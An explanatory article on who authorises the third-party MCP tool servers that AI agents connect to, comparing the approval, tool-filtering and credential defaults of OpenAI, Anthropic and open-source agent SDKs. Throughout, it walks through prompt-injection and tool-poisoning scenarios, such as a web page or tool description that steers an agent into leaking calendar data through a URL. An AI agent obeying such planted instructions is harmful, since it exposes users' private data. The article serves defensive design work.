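# Who decides which third-party tool servers an AI agent may use: authorisation in agent SDKs

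## Tool servers, agent SDKs and the decisions someone has to make

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a request, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. A model produces only text, so it needs tools to do things like look up a meeting or change a file. Tools are functions that ordinary software runs when the model's output calls them. A tool server is a program or remote service that offers such tools. A calendar company or a code-hosting company may run one, and a hobbyist may publish one that reads web pages.

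Agents and tool servers now usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), puts downloads of its main software libraries at close to half a billion a month. That figure includes automated rebuilds, so it is a poor measure of how many agents exist, but a default in this software still reaches a great many machines.

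An agent SDK (software development kit) is a library for building agents. The developer gives it a model, some instructions and a list of tool servers, and the library connects to them. Each entry on the list is often just a web address or a start command. Many of these servers belong to third parties whom neither the developer nor the user knows. Someone has to decide whether to trust them, and with most agent SDKs that is the developer who wrote the list, whether or not they saw it as a decision about trust.

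### From a server list to an action

Suppose a developer builds a scheduling assistant and lists two servers. One is a calendar server, which a small company runs on the internet and which holds a key to the user's work calendar. The other is a web reader, a downloaded program that fetches public web pages. In MCP's vocabulary the application that runs the assistant is the host. It opens a separate connection to each server through a component with the name "client". The protocol's maintainers walk through what happens next in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*:

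1. The host connects. It reaches the calendar server over the web. It starts the web reader as a program on its own machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, an arrangement known as the stdio transport. Starting a local server means running its author's code, which is why this step became the subject of a dispute in 2026.
2. The host asks each server for its tools with a `tools/list` message. For every tool the server returns a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the parameters it accepts. All of this text comes from whoever wrote the server.
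3. The host merges the lists and puts them into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it produces an answer.
4. The model writes out the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The host picks this up and passes it to the right server as a `tools/call` message.
5. The server does the work and returns a result. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it and carries on.

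The sample code in the walkthrough is only a few lines long. It loops over every connected server, adds every tool it finds to the model's list, and calls whichever tool the model names. Nothing in the code lets a person or a rule refuse. Real hosts often add checks that teaching code leaves out, but the sample shows that a tool can run without them.

### Prompt injection

A language model takes in the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. Prompt injection exploits this. It is text from an outside source that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. If the web reader fetches a conference page on which someone has hidden an order to copy next week's meetings into the next web address the assistant opens, the model may obey. Both servers have then worked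 exactly as advertised. (When the planted text sits in a tool's own name, description or parameters, the attack goes by the name of tool poisoning.)

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to see into another. But the model receives output from all the servers and can combine it. An official Model Context Protocol explainer presents this as a benefit, using a travel planner with three servers in which a prompt from the travel server can lead the model to call a tool on the weather server. An attacker can use the same path, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, describes how one compromised server can plant instructions that steer later calls to uncompromised servers. An attacker may not need a server at all. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted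 prompt into a stolen credential*, gives the example of an injection that arrives in a Jira ticket, which many people in a company, and sometimes its customers, can write.

### Four decisions

Someone can refuse at four points between the server list and the finished action. *Admission* is the decision to let the host launch or connect to a server. *Exposure* is the choice of which of an admitted server's tools, with their descriptions, the model sees. *Call approval* is the decision, by a person or by code, to let a particular call run. *Credential scope* is what the access token or key given to a server allows it to do.

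Admission and exposure are separate steps, although much software connects to a server and shows the model everything on it at once. Model Context Protocol guidance for client builders describes hosts that fetch every tool definition but withhold them from the model until a task needs them. In the guidance's example, this cuts the text in the model's context from about 150,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 2,000. The purpose is to save space, and the model can still search for the remaining tools, but a host can also use this method to withhold tool descriptions for safety.

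The scheduling assistant shows that one of the four decisions can fail even when another is made correctly. Suppose the developer has vetted both servers properly and was right to admit them, since neither is malicious. The hidden instruction on the conference page still gets the model to open a URL containing the user's meetings. If the host approves every page fetch on the grounds that fetching only reads data, the request discloses the meetings. This is a failure of call approval, and better vetting of the servers would not have prevented it.

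Suppose the developer installed a look-alike of the web reader from an unknown author. The program offers the model one harmless tool, the user confirms each call, and the program holds no keys. But it has been running on the user's machine since the host launched it, and it may have copied files before the model requested any page. Red Hat advises running local servers in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can reach only what someone has explicitly allowed. A sandbox limits the damage from a badly chosen server, but the developer still should not have admitted it.

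The choice of which tools to show the model can also be the weak point. The calendar server may offer a tool for deleting a calendar alongside the one for reading it, though the assistant only needs to read. Once the delete tool is in the model's context, an injected instruction could get the model to call it, and the only safeguard may be a user who has already clicked through thirty dialogs that morning. A read-only key would make the deletion fail even if the user approved it. Even if the model sees only a reading tool and the user checks each call carefully, the calendar company may hold a key that permits writing, deleting and sharing. A thief who breaks into the company can use that key without involving the agent.

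### What MCP means by "authorisation"

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets access to a restricted server on behalf of the person whose data is there. It does not cover which servers an agent may use. It uses OAuth, the web standard behind the pages that ask whether an app may access your account. The client first makes a request without a token. The server rejects the request and directs the client to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for it. The client opens that service in the user's browser, the user agrees, and the client receives an access token, which it attaches to every later request. The tool server must check that the token is valid and meant only for that server.

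All this lets the calendar company decide whether to let the assistant in. The host must separately decide whether to trust the calendar company enough to connect to its server and show its tool descriptions to the model. OAuth does not help with that decision, because a malicious server can specify its own authorisation server, accept correctly formed tokens and pass every check in the chapter.

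The OAuth rules do affect the host's side when it comes to credential scope. Tokens carry scopes, short labels such as `files:read`, and the maintainers tell clients to request only the ones they need. Their order of preference is less strict, however. A client should request the scopes that the server specifies when it refuses the first request or, if it specifies none, every scope the server lists as supported. The server's operator therefore proposes how much access the token will carry, and the user accepts or rejects it on the consent page. This is reasonable with an honest server, since the token works only there. A wide scope matters more if somebody steals the token or manipulates the agent that holds it.

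The whole scheme is also optional, and it covers only servers that the host reaches over the web. According to the same text, local servers on the stdio transport should not follow it and should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings present when the program starts. MCP's authorisation chapter therefore does not apply to the web reader in the example.

### What the revision of 28 July 2026 changed

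MCP launched with no authorisation framework. In Dhamsania's timeline the maintainers added one based on OAuth in March 2025, tied tokens to particular servers that June, recommended a new way of registering clients in November 2025, and tightened the rules again on 28 July 2026. (Dhamsania also writes that MCP never standardised how callers prove who they are. That overstates it, given the timeline. For remote servers that adopt the OAuth rules, it did.)

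Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. The most important closes a security gap that is wider in MCP than usual. As Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains, OAuth developed around many apps using one login provider, whereas an MCP host is one client connecting to many servers, each perhaps with its own authorisation server. An attacker who runs one of these authorisation servers can try to make the client attribute an honest server's response to the wrong party. The client might then hand over its authorisation code, a one-time voucher exchanged for a token.

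Under the new rules, the client records which authorisation server it is using before it sends the user there. If the response identifies its issuer, the client must compare that issuer with the recorded one, character for character, before it passes the authorisation code to anyone. If the server has advertised that it identifies itself in responses but the issuer is missing, the client must reject the response. If the server neither advertises the feature nor uses it, the client proceeds as before, so the protection depends on authorisation servers adopting the feature. The maintainers expect a later revision to require servers to include the issuer.

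The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists two more changes. Clients must store credentials under the name of the authorisation server that issued them and must never present them to a different one. The maintainers also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register itself with an authorisation server on the spot, in favour of having the client identify itself by a web address that holds its description. The remaining, smaller refinements concern how desktop programs declare themselves, how long-running clients renew tokens, how a client asks for further scopes without losing the ones it has, and where it finds a server's metadata.

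Every one of these makes it safer for a client to log in to a server, and none of them bears on whether the host should have chosen that server. Tigera argues that they also leave open whether a given agent should make a given call with given arguments, and who keeps a record of it. The company sells a product for exactly that gap, so its emphasis is no surprise, but the text of the revision bears it out. (Tigera says that OAuth settles "admission", by which it means a server admitting a client, the opposite direction from the host admitting a server.)

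Kale goes further, arguing that the July revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers. That seems half right. The revision abolished protocol-level sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the model a handle, an identifying string that the model passes back later. Kale warns that an attacker who plants or reads a handle through prompt injection holds a valid credential. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises servers that authenticate their callers to treat a handle only as a name and to check the caller's rights on every call. Kale's warning therefore applies to servers that ignore this advice and to those that don't authenticate callers, where the handle alone grants access. The revision did not shift the choice of servers to developers, because the protocol had never controlled that choice.

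### Consent that the protocol cannot enforce

In the draft overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the maintainers write that tools amount to arbitrary code execution, that users must understand and agree to all data access and operations, and that "hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". They also acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is because a protocol governs the messages that pass between programs, and a `tools/call` message looks the same whether a person considered it carefully or nobody saw it.

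The sentence about consent is also weaker than it first appears, because its "must" is in lower case. The overview follows the usual convention of internet standards, by which "MUST" and "SHOULD" have binding force only in capitals. In the chapter on tools, the capitalised rule is that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and "SHOULD" allows developers to depart from a rule for good reason. A developer whose agent runs overnight with no user present can therefore depart from this one and still claim to follow the specification.

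The strictest rule of this kind concerns annotations, the labels a server uses to describe how its tools behave, for instance that a tool only reads data. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Someone must decide which servers to trust before a client can apply this rule, and the rule includes no test for doing so. The protection it offers therefore depends on how well that decision is made.

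One Model Context Protocol proposal does address how servers are admitted, but only for clients that let people install a local server with one click. It requires these clients to apply security controls before they run any command, and cites the consent dialogs in the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor as existing practice. A developer who writes a server into an SDK's list skips the one-click installation, so there is no click that could trigger a consent dialog.

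### Who could decide

In the maintainers' architecture, the host controls which connections to open, enforces security policy and handles consent. But the host is a program, so there is still the question of which decisions fall to the people who write it, configure it and use it.

The people who write the protocol can set what every compliant client must do, but they cannot see any particular server list. SDK maintainers write the code that handles every listed server. They could make it refuse, warn or ask by default, but they do not know what the finished agent is for. Organisations that deploy agents can keep an allowlist of approved servers or route traffic through a gateway, an intermediary that applies their rules. The July revision makes this easier for gateways by putting the names of the method and the tool in each web request's headers, which a gateway can read without opening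 the message. End users know best what they want done and whose data is at stake, but they are the least able to judge an unfamiliar program from its name and a paragraph of description.

On the server side, registries, the catalogues from which people find and install servers, could inspect what they list, and operators can limit what their own servers do. Salesforce's *Best Practices*, for example, stresses that every MCP call runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. This limits the scope of the credentials, but an administrator's permissions are broad, and an agent can follow an injected instruction without exceeding the user's permissions. Operators also cannot vouch for the other servers on an agent's list, because they cannot see them.

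There is a strong case for letting the application developer decide which tool servers an agent may use, because the developer picks the servers, usually supplies the keys, and knows what the agent is for and which tools it needs. The case for leaving the developer to decide without help is weaker, since a developer who can name the right calendar server may have no way to tell what its operator will change next month.

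## OpenAI and Anthropic: the developer picks the servers, the SDK controls the calls

OpenAI's and Anthropic's SDKs connect to whatever servers the developer lists. Their controls then determine which tools reach the model and which calls run. The defaults differ between the two companies, and even between two language versions of the same OpenAI library. A developer who keeps the defaults can therefore get an agent that requests approval before every call or one that never does.

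### The Responses API asks before each call

The Responses API is the web interface through which a developer's program sends requests to OpenAI's models. A request can include tool servers. For the calendar server in the scheduling example, the entry might look like this in Python:

```python
{
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "calendar",
    "server_url": CALENDAR_URL,
    "authorization": user_token,
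    "allowed_tools": ["list_events"],
}
```

OpenAI's machines then contact the server, fetch its tool list and send the tool calls. According to OpenAI, this works with any server on the public internet that implements MCP's remote transport, and with private servers behind a company firewall through a tunnel program. The developer therefore authorises the calendar server by entering its address. The API connects to remote servers even though OpenAI warns that it has not verified them and that a malicious one can steal anything that enters the model's context.

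The `allowed_tools` line makes the API import only `list_events`, so a deletion tool on the same server never reaches the model. Without the line, the API imports every tool the server offers. OpenAI first presents the setting as a way to reduce cost and delay, since a server can have dozens of tools, and only later recommends it for controlling sensitive actions.

Call approval is on unless the developer turns it off. The entry above has no `require_approval` setting, so when the model tries to read the calendar, the API holds the call and returns an approval request with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's program approves or refuses in a further request, and each approval covers one call. The program may ask a person or decide by itself, and the API treats both answers the same way.

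OpenAI describes this default as approval before any data goes to the server, which slightly overstates the protection. Approval covers only tool calls, and the API has to fetch the tool list before the model can pick a tool. If the server requires a login, it will normally have received the user's access token before the first approval request, because an MCP client attaches the token to every request it sends.

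The quickstart example turns approval off with `"require_approval": "never"`. OpenAI gives its reason next to the code: the server in the example holds only OpenAI's public documentation, its tools only read, and it needs no login. Developers should use approvals, OpenAI adds, when they share sensitive data. That is a sound reason for that server. But people copy quickstarts, and the setting stays in place when a developer swaps in another address. OpenAI also uses the same line in an example that reads a user's Google Calendar with the user's own token, where the stated reason no longer fits. (That example uses a "connector", a built-in link to a popular service, which OpenAI no longer supports for its newest models.)

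A developer can instead exempt some tools by name and leave approval on for the rest. This is the better design, since a tool the server adds later won't be on the list and should still trigger a request. However, in *Response API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that an empty list of exempt tools switched off every approval request, when it should have exempted nothing. The workaround was to send `"always"` whenever the list was empty. This is a single report from someone who admits to having stopped testing early, and OpenAI may have fixed the bug since, but it is worth testing the empty case in any code that fills in such a list.

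Beyond these settings, OpenAI mostly offers advice. It recommends servers that the service provider hosts, such as Stripe's own server for Stripe payments, over a third party's version. It tells developers to be especially careful with "aggregators", which pass requests to a service that somebody else runs, and to review how they use the data. It also recommends logging whatever goes to a server, which can reveal a leak, but only after the data has gone. If storage is on, the API keeps these records for 30 days, unless the organisation has a zero-retention arrangement.

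The developer also chooses the scope of the credentials. The API does not store the token sent in the `authorization` field, so the program must send it with every request. This makes theft from OpenAI less likely but does not limit how the server uses the token. Developers also cannot always use a narrow token. OpenAI's Gmail connector has five tools that search and read mail, all of which require the `gmail.modify` scope. The model can only read mail with these tools, but someone who stole the token could do more than that.

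### The Agents SDK changes the default

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for running an agent's whole loop, comes in Python and JavaScript versions. In both, a developer can attach a server as a hosted tool, which OpenAI's machines contact through the Responses API. The developer's own program can instead connect to the server, either over the web or by starting it on the same machine. OpenAI calls servers connected this second way "local", even though some run on other people's computers.

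OpenAI's JavaScript and Python SDKs have opposite approval defaults for hosted servers. In the JavaScript guide, OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the approval setting defaults to `'never'`. In the Python guide, OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)*, the developer's settings mirror the data sent to the Responses API, so if the developer leaves approval out, the API's own default should apply and every call should wait for approval. Neither guide explains the difference.

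OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* gives Python and JavaScript samples that attach the same code-documentation server. The Python sample contains the line `"require_approval": "never"`, and the JavaScript sample has no approval setting, but both agents will run calls without asking. A Python developer can see that approval is off and can restore it by deleting the line. Nothing in the JavaScript sample shows that approval is off, and anyone who learned the default from the Responses API would expect the agent to ask.

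With local servers, calls run without approval in both languages unless the developer adds a check. The Python version has a `require_approval` option, which OpenAI describes as a way to switch approval on. In OpenAI's example, only the tool `delete_file` needs approval, so if the server later added a tool called `erase_folder`, it would presumably run without approval. The JavaScript version documents a filter for choosing which tools the model sees, but no approval option for local servers. OpenAI openly leaves this responsibility to the developer, and recommends this kind of connection on the grounds that "your runtime owns the connection, approvals, and network boundaries".

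Connecting to a local server often means starting a program, and several of OpenAI's samples do so with the command `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem`. The `npx` tool runs a software package, first downloading it from the public npm catalogue if it is not already on the machine. It normally asks before installing anything, but `-y` answers yes in advance, which removes the only question that might have come up at launch. The command also names no version. A later Korean edition of the JavaScript guide, OpenAI's *모델 컨텍스트 프로토콜 (MCP)*, starts a package that the developer has already installed. This is an improvement because the developer chooses the program once, when they are likely to be thinking about it. The approval default for hosted servers is still `'never'` in that edition.

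With OpenAI's newer Agents API, OpenAI runs the loop, so the developer's application need not handle each call. OpenAI's *MCP connections* explains how to limit the tools and supply credentials, but mentions no approval setting. The service can also start stdio servers in an environment on OpenAI's machines instead of the developer's computer. But OpenAI does not support restricted or disabled networking for these servers, and any code in the environment can read the credentials stored there, so a malicious server could read them and send them out. OpenAI suggests keeping secrets outside the environment, behind a trusted proxy that adds them to requests.

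### The Claude Agent SDK blocks calls until the developer permits them

The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's library for building agents and runs on the same software as its coding agent, Claude Code. The scheduling assistant with both of its servers might look like this:

```python
ClaudeAgentOptions(
    mcp_servers={
        "calendar": {
            "type": "http",
            "url": CALENDAR_URL,
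            "headers": {"Authorization": f"Bearer {user_token}"},
        },
        "web": {"command": "npx", "args": ["-y", "web-reader"]},
    },
    allowed_tools=["mcp__calendar__list_events"],
)
```

According to Anthropic's *Connect to external tools with MCP*, the SDK registers the servers in this list at startup. It launches the web reader immediately and delays the model's first turn until the reader connects, for up to 30 seconds by default. It also connects to the calendar server at startup, unless it has saved the tool list from an earlier connection. In that case, it gives the model the saved list and connects when the model first calls one of that server's tools.

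The developer may also admit servers without listing them. By default, the SDK loads the servers named in a file called `.mcp.json` in the root of the project. If the developer wrote the project alone, this is just another place to keep the list. But if the agent reviews code that the developer downloaded from strangers, those strangers may have chosen the servers by including such a file. Anthropic mentions no confirmation step in its instructions for the file. A developer can stop the SDK from loading it by setting the `settingSources` option explicitly and leaving out `"project"`.

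By default, all the tools on a connected server are available to the model through a tool search that loads their full definitions on demand.

The SDK is stricter about calls. Claude can see MCP tools but cannot call them without explicit permission. In the example, `allowed_tools` gives this permission to `list_events`, which then runs without a prompt. OpenAI's Responses API has a setting with the same name that works differently. It hides every tool that isn't listed, and calls to the listed tools still wait for approval. Anthropic's setting leaves the other tools visible and lets the listed ones run without approval. A developer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and reuses the setting to narrow what the model sees may remove an approval check instead.

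For other calls, the developer can write a function named `canUseTool` that decides each case. According to Anthropic, the SDK first applies any deny rules, which block the call, and then any ask rules, which send it to the function for confirmation.

The `bypassPermissions` mode approves every MCP tool and switches off most other safety prompts, although deny and ask rules still apply. Anthropic calls it broader than necessary for MCP access and says to use it only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines. The milder `acceptEdits` mode approves file changes but no MCP tools, so a developer who tries it and finds a calendar tool still blocked might switch to `bypassPermissions`.

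The developer also supplies the keys, as environment variables for a local program or as headers for a remote server. The SDK does not open a browser for an OAuth login, so the application has to obtain the token. If the token is missing, the agent continues without that server's tools, and Claude may use its built-in tools instead. Anthropic tells developers to check the server's status before they trust the result.

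The table shows what each toolkit does when a developer adds a server and sets nothing else.

| Toolkit | Who admits the server | Tools open to the model | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API | Developer | All | Wait for approval |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, hosted server, Python | Developer | All | Wait for approval (the API's default) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, hosted server, JavaScript | Developer | All | Run |
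| OpenAI Agents SDK, local server, either language | Developer | All | Run |
| Claude Agent SDK | Developer, or whoever wrote the project's `.mcp.json` | All, through tool search | Blocked |

In every row, the server gets whatever token the developer passes along, with whatever scope that token has, so the table has no column for credentials. Without a token, a remote server gets no credentials, but a local program still has the rights of the account that started it, which often include reading the files where other programs store their keys.

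### What permission to call does not cover

All these approval settings take effect when the model tries to use a tool, after the host has connected to the server and fetched its tool descriptions. The code in OpenAI's *MCP Servers*, from an older version of the Python SDK, raises an error if a program requests the tool list before connecting to the server.

The look-alike web reader from the earlier example could therefore copy files even if the developer who listed it in Claude's SDK granted it no permissions. A local server in OpenAI's Agents SDK could do the same. Remote servers called through the Responses API avoid this problem because they run on their operators' machines.

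Tool poisoning also bypasses call approval. The description of a weather tool on a malicious server might contain an instruction to put the user's next three meetings into the assistant's web searches. Those searches go to a different server, which the developer may have approved in advance, so blocking every tool on the malicious server does not stop them.

OpenAI has safeguards to detect and block hidden instructions of this kind, but it still tells developers to connect only to servers they trust. Filtering tools helps more than approving calls, because a description that never reaches the model cannot mislead it. A developer who allows only one of a server's forty tools keeps the other thirty-nine descriptions from the model, but the server's operator also wrote the remaining description and controls the results that tool returns, so either could still contain hidden instructions.

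Permission can be too coarse even for the calls it covers. Anthropic's guide includes an example with DBHub, a server that lets an agent query a database through a single tool named `execute_sql`. An agent with permission to use that tool can run any database command the model writes, including one that deletes records. To prevent this, Anthropic sets DBHub to read-only in the server's own configuration file, so that it rejects commands that change data. This works as long as DBHub contains no malicious code or bugs. A read-only database account would give the same protection without relying on DBHub, though it would not stop DBHub from copying the data it reads.

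### When a server adds a tool

In Claude's SDK, a developer can permit a whole server with a wildcard. For example, the entry `mcp__calendar__*` covers every tool whose name begins with the calendar server's prefix. Anthropic recommends this over `bypassPermissions` because a wildcard "grants exactly the MCP server you want and nothing more".

The developer picks the server, but the server's operator decides which tools it offers. The SDK builds each tool's name from the developer's label for the server and the operator's name for the tool. If the developer has allowed `mcp__calendar__*` and the calendar company later adds `delete_calendar`, the new tool becomes `mcp__calendar__delete_calendar`, which matches the wildcard. Once the SDK has fetched the new tool list, the agent can call the tool without a permission prompt, even though the developer has done nothing and may not know it exists.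 If the developer had allowed only `mcp__calendar__list_events`, the model would still see the new tool, but its calls to it would be blocked.

A wildcard can also be too broad from the start. One of Anthropic's samples asks the agent to list the files in a project but permits every tool on a file server, including those that write files. Further down, another sample uses the same server but permits only reading files and listing directories. Anthropic's GitHub example is narrower still, with a read-only token and permission for one tool, `list_issues`. Anthropic's quickstart uses a wildcard, but like OpenAI's quickstart, it connects to the vendor's own documentation server, where little can go wrong.

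Anthropic made the opposite choice in Managed Agents, a service in which it runs the agent for the developer. By default, its own built-in tools run freely, but MCP tools need approval. Anthropic explains that this prevents tools a server adds later from running without approval. Anthropic's *权限策略*, the Chinese edition of the same guide, describes how the session pauses, reports which calls are waiting, and continues once the application has allowed or denied each one. A developer can still let a whole server run without approval, but then, as with the wildcard, any tools the server adds later will run without approval too.

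Anthropic's reason for this default applies equally to its SDK. But the SDK permits nothing until the developer writes a rule, so using a wildcard is at least a deliberate choice. OpenAI's JavaScript SDK permits every tool on a hosted server by default, and the developer has to add restrictions. None of these settings detects when a server changes what a tool does but keeps its name, a danger OpenAI also mentions.

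### What only the developer knows

The best argument for leaving these decisions to the developer is that nobody else has the information needed to make them. Whether a call to `search_events` is harmless depends on whose calendar it is and where the results go next. In an example from OpenAI, which works like the conference page in the scheduling case, a web page causes an agent to look up a customer in a company's records and then fetch a URL containing the customer's email address.

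For an agent that has to compare a public announcement with private customer records, OpenAI suggests splitting the job into two requests. The first has only web search and collects the public facts. The second receives the relevant facts and has access only to the customer records. This prevents the leak, because no request can both read the private data and reach the web. But an SDK could not make this split unprompted, because all it has for each server is an address and a list of tools. The developer knows which server holds private records and whether the agent can still do its job when no request can use both servers.

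The same holds for much of the configuration in this section. Only the developer knows whether an agent that answers questions about sign-ups ever needs to write to the database, or whether three named GitHub tools are enough. An SDK with built-in guesses about these needs would either break working agents or allow too much, and developers would learn to override it.

The argument is weaker for admission. A developer who knows what an agent is for knows which kind of server it needs, but not whether a particular operator is honest or competent. OpenAI may well be better placed to judge that, because its machines carry the traffic to every server that developers reach through the Responses API, and it asks people to report malicious ones. A vendor that knew a server to be malicious could refuse to connect to it without knowing anything about the developer's application. The developer's knowledge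 is a good reason to give the developer the last word, but it doesn't follow that the vendor should do nothing beforehand.

The argument also assumes that the developer has made a decision. With the Claude Agent SDK, that is usually true of calls, because nothing runs until someone grants permission. But if a JavaScript developer attaches a hosted server without reading the options table, the agent runs every call without the developer having decided to allow it, so the developer's knowledge of the data plays no part in the outcome.

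### When nobody is really approving

An approval step is only as reliable as the person or program that responds to it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that "a person or policy" can approve or reject a sensitive action. In its sample code, the agent pauses for approval before cancelling a customer's order. The program then loops over the waiting calls, prints "Approval required" for each, and approves them all. OpenAI presumably means this to show where a real check would go, but the code runs as written. A developer who pastes it in has an agent that pauses before every sensitive action and then always goes ahead.

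Approval by code can also work well. OpenAI's Python guide shows a function that approves one tool, which reads project metadata, and rejects all others, including any it does not recognise, with a note to escalate to a human reviewer. Fatigue does not affect its decisions, but it checks only the tool's name, and the danger is often in the arguments. OpenAI's *human in the loop* explains that in the JavaScript version, once an approval function returns a decision, the run continues without waiting for a person.

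A human reviewer can notice an odd argument, but not reliably after checking forty calls in a morning. The Python version of OpenAI's SDK lets a reviewer approve a tool permanently, and later calls to it then proceed without a prompt, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. This saves the reviewer from approving each call, but it allows the tool to run with any arguments after the reviewer has checked only one set.

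Ou argues in a blog post that confirmation fatigue makes approving each call no safer than requiring no approval. Ou draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which argues that an agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed carries risks similar to those of a fully autonomous one. Ou's claim seems too strong in general, because a person who approves two payments a week can read both. It is far more plausible for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day. Ou proposes sorting calls by risk, so that the safe majority run without approval and people review only the dangerous few, but the developer still has to do the sorting.

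Many agents also run when no one is there to approve their calls. If the scheduling assistant tidies the calendar at three in the morning, an approval request can wait, fail or get an automatic answer. OpenAI's SDK supports waiting by letting the program save the paused run to a database and resume it once someone has decided. This works for a refund that can go out the next day, but not for a job that has to finish before the office opens. A developer with such a job will be tempted to approve everything in advance.

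OpenAI gives its most careful advice on this to developers doing authorised cybersecurity work. It tells them to check the target, the arguments and the caller's identity against a written scope, to give a separate reviewer the exact action, and to "fail closed" (not run the call) if the review times out. There is no obvious reason for other agents, such as one that manages a calendar, to skip these checks. OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer, but applications built on the Responses API or the Agents SDK do not inherit it, so developers must add their own.

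When an assistant is running unattended and the developer has set no approval rule, Claude's SDK refuses a tool call, the Responses API holds it until the program approves or rejects it, and the JavaScript Agents SDK makes it.

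## Open-source frameworks: warnings, trust flags and filters

Many developers build agents with an open-source framework instead of a model company's own SDK. Five such frameworks are CrewAI, LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), Microsoft's Agent Framework and smolagents. Smolagents comes from Hugging Face, which runs the Hub, a large site for sharing AI models and tools. In all five, the developer chooses which servers an agent may use, and a call normally runs as soon as the model makes it, much as in OpenAI's JavaScript SDK. The frameworks differ mainly in the obstacles a developer faces when adding an unfamiliar server.

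| Framework | What the developer passes in | Confirmation before connecting | Tool filter | Approval of calls by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, `ToolCollection.from_mcp` | Start command or web address | `trust_remote_code=True`, or loading fails | By hand | No |
| smolagents, `MCPClient` | Start command or web address | None | By hand | No |
| CrewAI, `MCPServerAdapter` | Start command or web address | None, only written advice | Not mentioned in the security guidance | No, but a developer can add a blocking hook |
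| LangChain, `MCPAdapter` | Web address, script path, configuration dictionary or ready-made client | None, but it refuses text strings that aren't web addresses | By hand | No, but a developer can add a check |
| Google ADK, `McpToolset` | Start command or web address | None | Optional `tool_filter` | No, opt-in and experimental |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Start command or web address | None | Optional `allowed_tools` | Usually no, set with `approval_mode` |

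The framework returns the server's tools as an ordinary Python list, so the developer can remove some by hand before creating the agent.

### Two routes into smolagents

smolagents can load tools from the Hub or from an MCP server. A Hub tool is a piece of Python that somebody has published there, and loading it means downloading the code and running it on the developer's machine. For this reason, Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* requires the developer to pass `trust_remote_code=True`. The flag is off by default, and the API reference is clear about what happens without it: loading fails. According to Hugging Face, setting the flag means that the developer understands the risk and trusts the tool.

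`ToolCollection.from_mcp`, which loads the tools of an MCP server, has the same flag with the same default, and fails in the same way. Hugging Face first released the function without the flag and added it in a later change, which is listed in the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI, a service for checking Python packages. Programs that already used the function would have stopped working until their developers set the flag. Hugging Face calls the smolagents interface experimental and warns that it may change at any time, which probably made it easier to add the flag.

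But smolagents has another class for the same job, `MCPClient`, and it has no trust flag. For the web reader in the scheduling example, the two routes look like this:

```python
server = StdioServerParameters(command="uvx", args=["web-reader"])

# Fails without the flag
with ToolCollection.from_mcp(server, trust_remote_code=True) as found:
    agent = CodeAgent(tools=[*found.tools], model=model)

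# Connects without any flag
with MCPClient(server) as tools:
    agent = CodeAgent(tools=tools, model=model)
```

`MCPClient` and `from_mcp` both start the same program with the same access to the machine. `MCPClient` connects as soon as the developer's code creates it. Hugging Face puts it first in the guide and recommends it for the control it gives over connections, so a developer who reads from the top may never see the trust flag. Hugging Face does print the same warning with both routes, advising developers to verify a server's source and integrity and noting that stdio servers always execute code on their machine. For `from_mcp`, the warning appears just below links to two outside catalogues with hundreds of servers to try.

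The flag also covers sources that vary widely in how easily they can be checked. A Hub tool's code must be self-contained, and all of its logic sits in one file, `tool.py`. A developer can read that file in a few minutes, and Hugging Face says always to do so. Passing a `revision` fixes which version smolagents downloads, but the guide's example omits it, so the code that runs later may differ from the code the developer read. A local MCP server may pull in dozens of other packages. A remote server usually provides no code to read, and `from_mcp` still requires the flag, even though Hugging Face notes that remote servers do not run code on the developer's machine. In that case, the developer mostly accepts the risk that the server's text misleads the model, which the words "trust remote code" do not describe.

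Neither route limits credentials. Hugging Face's examples with a local server pass it `**os.environ`, which copies every environment variable from the developer's own program, commonly including API keys. The server in the example searches medical papers, yet it would start with the model provider's keys and anything else in the environment. Passing only the variables the server needs would be safer. The example does pin the server's version (`pubmedmcp@0.1.3`), which is more careful than the unversioned commands in OpenAI's samples.

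### What the trust flag is worth

With one argument, the flag makes an implicit decision explicit in the code. A reviewer can search a project for `trust_remote_code=True` to find where somebody accepted outside code, and check the version history to see who added each use. A company could have its automatic checks reject any new use that a security team hasn't seen. Forgetting the flag is also safe, because the program stops instead of connecting.

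Searching smolagents code for the trust flag finds every server only if the flag covers every route. The flag doesn't cover `MCPClient`, so the search will miss any server connected that way. That could be worse than having no flag if a team assumes the results are complete.

The flag is a yes-or-no setting that is not tied to a particular server. If a developer changes the server address on the line above, the "yes" also applies to the new server, even if nobody has considered whether to trust it. smolagents does not use the flag to verify anything, such as who published the server, whether the program matches a known version or what the tool descriptions say. Once the flag is set, all the server's tools are available unless the developer removes some, and the guide does not describe a step for approving calls.

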